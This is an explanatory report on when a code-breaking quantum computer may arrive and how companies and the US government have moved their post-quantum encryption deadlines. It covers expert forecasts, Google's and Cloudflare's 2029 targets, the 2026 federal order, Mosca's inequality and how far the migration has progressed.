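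The two studies are hard to reconcile. The later group gave a median initial risk of 0.3%, even though AI had already passed the virology test that the earlier experts thought would raise the risk to 1.5%. The groups were different, and the later definition also covered outbreaks that cause a trillion dollars of damage, but the broader definition should, if anything, have raised the estimate. People may be poor at predicting how much a new capability would worry them once it exists. The later group also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their initial answers running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

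### Companies move to 2029

Decisions about encryption are indirect evidence, but they require more resources than forecasts do, because a company that commits to replacing its encryption sooner has to take engineers away from other work.

When Google published Gidney's result in 2025, it pointed to NIST's dates of 2030 and 2035 and did not change its own target. On 25 March 2026, the company announced that it would complete its own migration by 2029. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* attributes the 2029 date to progress in hardware, error correction, and estimates of the resources needed for factoring.

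EFF's *Yikes, Encryption's Y2K Moment is Coming Years Early* (2026) attributes the new date to two research papers. Google's announcement mentions neither, and Google's paper on elliptic curves came out six days later, as Bloomberg Government's *Google Paper Warns Crypto on Quantum Risk Ahead of 2029 Timeline* (2026) reported. Google's managers presumably knew about the company's unpublished work, but its public statement attributes the new date only partly to algorithms.

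Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, followed on 7 April with a target of 2029 for all its products (Cloudflare, 2026). It had previously planned for attacks in 2035 or later. It chose the earlier date because advances in hardware, error correction and algorithms had arrived together, and each makes the others more useful. Its engineers considered the Oratomic design a bigger breakthrough than Google's circuits.

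Google now puts authentication, which depends on digital signatures, ahead of the remaining work on encryption. This change may be more informative than the deadline year. Nobody can forge the signatures until a sufficiently powerful quantum computer exists, so replacing them is urgent only if that computer is close. Cloudflare infers that Google is worried about an attack as early as 2030, though Google has not given that date.

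Neither company cited AI as a reason for its 2029 target. Officials first cited AI as a reason to move faster in December, when the NSA issued its advisory about weaknesses that AI models had found.

### What the US government ordered

Before 2026, US federal agencies were working towards a 2035 target for moving to post-quantum cryptography. Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography* traces that date to a 2022 presidential memorandum. President Trump signed a new order in June 2026. The official documents describe a less dramatic change than many news reports, which presented the order as a 2030 deadline. SecureWorld's *2030 Clock Is Ticking* (2026), for example, declared that the White House had "completely shattered the existing timeline".

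The White House order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) covers the most valuable and sensitive civilian systems. Agencies must switch these systems to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. The order also calls for a rule that would require many federal contractors to meet the new standards by the end of 2030. It doesn't set these dates for national security systems. The order is numbered 14409 on the White House website and 14412 in the official Federal Register, which has caused confusion in some accounts.

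Two days later, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, sent agencies their instructions. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) gives them until 2035 to finish the remaining systems. The new policy therefore sets the deadline for the most important systems four or five years earlier and leaves the final deadline unchanged.

The policy is weak evidence that officials reacted to the spring's research. They had been working on the guidance for about a year, and a draft was public by July 2025, according to Washington Technology's *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* (2026). Gidney's paper could have influenced the draft. The Google and Oratomic papers could not have prompted it, though they may have affected the final dates.

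| Decision | What has to change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential memorandum, 2022 | Most federal systems | 2035 |
| NIST draft guidance | Vulnerable methods deprecated, then disallowed | After 2030, after 2035 |
| NSA purchasing rule | New equipment for national security systems | From January 2027 |
| European Commission roadmap | Critical infrastructure | End of 2030 |
| Canadian roadmap | High-priority federal systems | End of 2031 |
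| Google, March 2026 | Its own systems | 2029 |
| Cloudflare, April 2026 | All its products | 2029, later moved to 2027 |
| US order, June 2026 | Priority civilian systems | End of 2030 for keys, end of 2031 for signatures |
| US memo, June 2026 | Remaining civilian systems | 2035 |

The NSA set its 2027 rule before any of the 2026 estimates appeared. The rule applies to purchases because a vulnerable device bought in 2027 might still be in use when the machine is built.

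### Mosca's inequality

Mosca is also known for a simple test of whether an organisation has started early enough. If $x$ is the number of years its data must stay secret, $y$ the number of years it needs to replace its encryption, and $z$ the number of years until an attack is possible, some of its data will be exposed when

$$x + y > z$$

The migration time counts because the organisation keeps sending vulnerable messages until it finishes.

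Suppose a company starts replacing its encryption in 2026 and needs four years to finish. Its contract negotiations have to stay secret for five years, so it needs nine years in total. It expects an attack to become possible in ten years, so it is safe. But if a better algorithm brings the attack forward by three years, to 2033, the company has only seven years and is too late.

Only some of the company's messages are exposed. A message sent in 2027 only has to stay secret until 2032, a year before the attack, but one sent in 2029 has to stay secret until 2034. If the company finished migrating in two years instead of four, it would be safe again despite the better algorithm.

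The same three-year shift makes no difference to data far from the boundary. With either date, records that must stay secret for 25 years are exposed and messages that matter for only one year are safe. The amount of harm an algorithm brings forward therefore depends on how much valuable data lies near the boundary.

### Earlier deadlines with the same forecast

Mosca's inequality uses a single date for the attack, but forecasts spread the probability over many years. A careful organisation plans for an early attack as well as for the most likely date, so a deadline can reasonably move even if the median forecast doesn't.

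Suppose a forecaster learns that atom-based machines may need far fewer qubits than expected, but still doubts that anyone can scale them up quickly. The forecaster might revise their probabilities as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Year | Chance of an attack by then, before | Chance of an attack by then, after |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 5% |
| 2033 | 5% | 15% |
| 2036 | 20% | 25% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |

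The median stays at 2040, but an organisation that accepts at most a 5% risk has to finish by 2030 instead of 2033.

The acceptable risk depends on what is at stake. If finishing a year earlier would cost a bank $10 million, and an attack during that unprotected year would cost it $1 billion, the earlier date is worth paying for if the chance that a machine exists by then exceeds 1%. The survey's 28% and 49% are both far above this threshold, so the choice between them hardly affects what the bank should do.

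US policy is consistent with such a calculation. Vought writes only that steady progress may produce a code-breaking machine "in the coming decade", which fits a Metaculus median of 2035 at least as well as it fits 2030. A deadline can also move for reasons unrelated to the threat, for example because standards are finished or products start to support them.

### Shared sources and interests

Several of the forecasts and deadlines rest on the same few papers. Gidney's paper influenced the expert survey, the Metaculus question and *Predicting 2030*. Cloudflare relied on the Google and Oratomic papers and treated Google's decision as a separate warning. If Gidney, Google and Oratomic have all underestimated the same engineering difficulty, most of these forecasts will be too early.

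Many of the people involved also gain from a sense of urgency. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that evolutionQ sells products and services for the migration. Ivezic runs a quantum consulting firm. Project Eleven, which announced a baseline date of 2033 for the first attack, sells post-quantum security for digital assets. Cloudflare's customers may value its early protection, and Google benefits if people believe that useful quantum computers are near.

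None of this makes the dates wrong. Mosca and Piani disclose their survey's weaknesses, and Ivezic criticises the survey even though its numbers help his business. Google and Cloudflare have also backed their opinions with expensive work, which is stronger evidence than a date in a press release. Still, a company can miss its own target without much penalty, so the targets will be better evidence once the companies meet the intermediate steps.

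People who are not quantum specialists often expect a code-breaking quantum computer much sooner than specialists do. BriefGlance's *Quantum Threat Looms as Cryptographic Readiness Lags* describes an industry survey in which 54% of US cybersecurity practitioners expected a quantum attack on RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography within five years. Yet only 40% of US organisations were preparing, down from 41% a year earlier. Either many respondents do not act on their forecasts, or they gave an answer familiar from recent news.

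### How far the defence has come

Post-quantum encryption already protects much ordinary web traffic. In 2022, Cloudflare turned it on for the websites it serves, and by April 2026 more than 65% of human traffic to its network used it. Someone who records that traffic today will not be able to read it later with Shor's algorithm. Better quantum factoring therefore no longer brings forward the date when its secrecy is lost, unless an attacker can force the connections back to older encryption methods.

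The 65% figure covers only the connection between users and Cloudflare, so it doesn't measure how much of the risk has gone. Messages sent before the change remain vulnerable, and what is still unprotected may include old systems with especially valuable data.

The switch to post-quantum signatures is less advanced. Cloudflare planned to support post-quantum authentication on connections to its customers' servers by mid-2026 and on connections to visitors by mid-2027. Browsers and other companies' software must support it too. As long as a server still accepts the old methods, an attacker may be able to force a connection to use them, so operators eventually have to switch them off. They must then replace any passwords and access codes that the old connections might have revealed. Cloudflare expected this work to take years.

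Early machines would probably be scarce and slow. An attacker who needs days or months to break each key would choose the few that give the most access, such as those that authenticate software updates or issue certificates for other websites. Replacing these keys first could postpone the worst harm even if most of the migration is unfinished. With a faster machine, the attacker could also break many ordinary keys and might prefer reading recorded messages to forging signatures, because forgeries are easier to notice.

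*Quantum Horizon* reaches a similar conclusion about cryptocurrencies. It forecasts enough time to replace most vulnerable signatures even if the machine arrives in 2035. It identifies governance as the main constraint, because a currency's users have to agree on the change. But about 2.3 million bitcoins would remain at risk, and none of the twenty largest cryptocurrencies had fully moved to post-quantum methods by June 2026.
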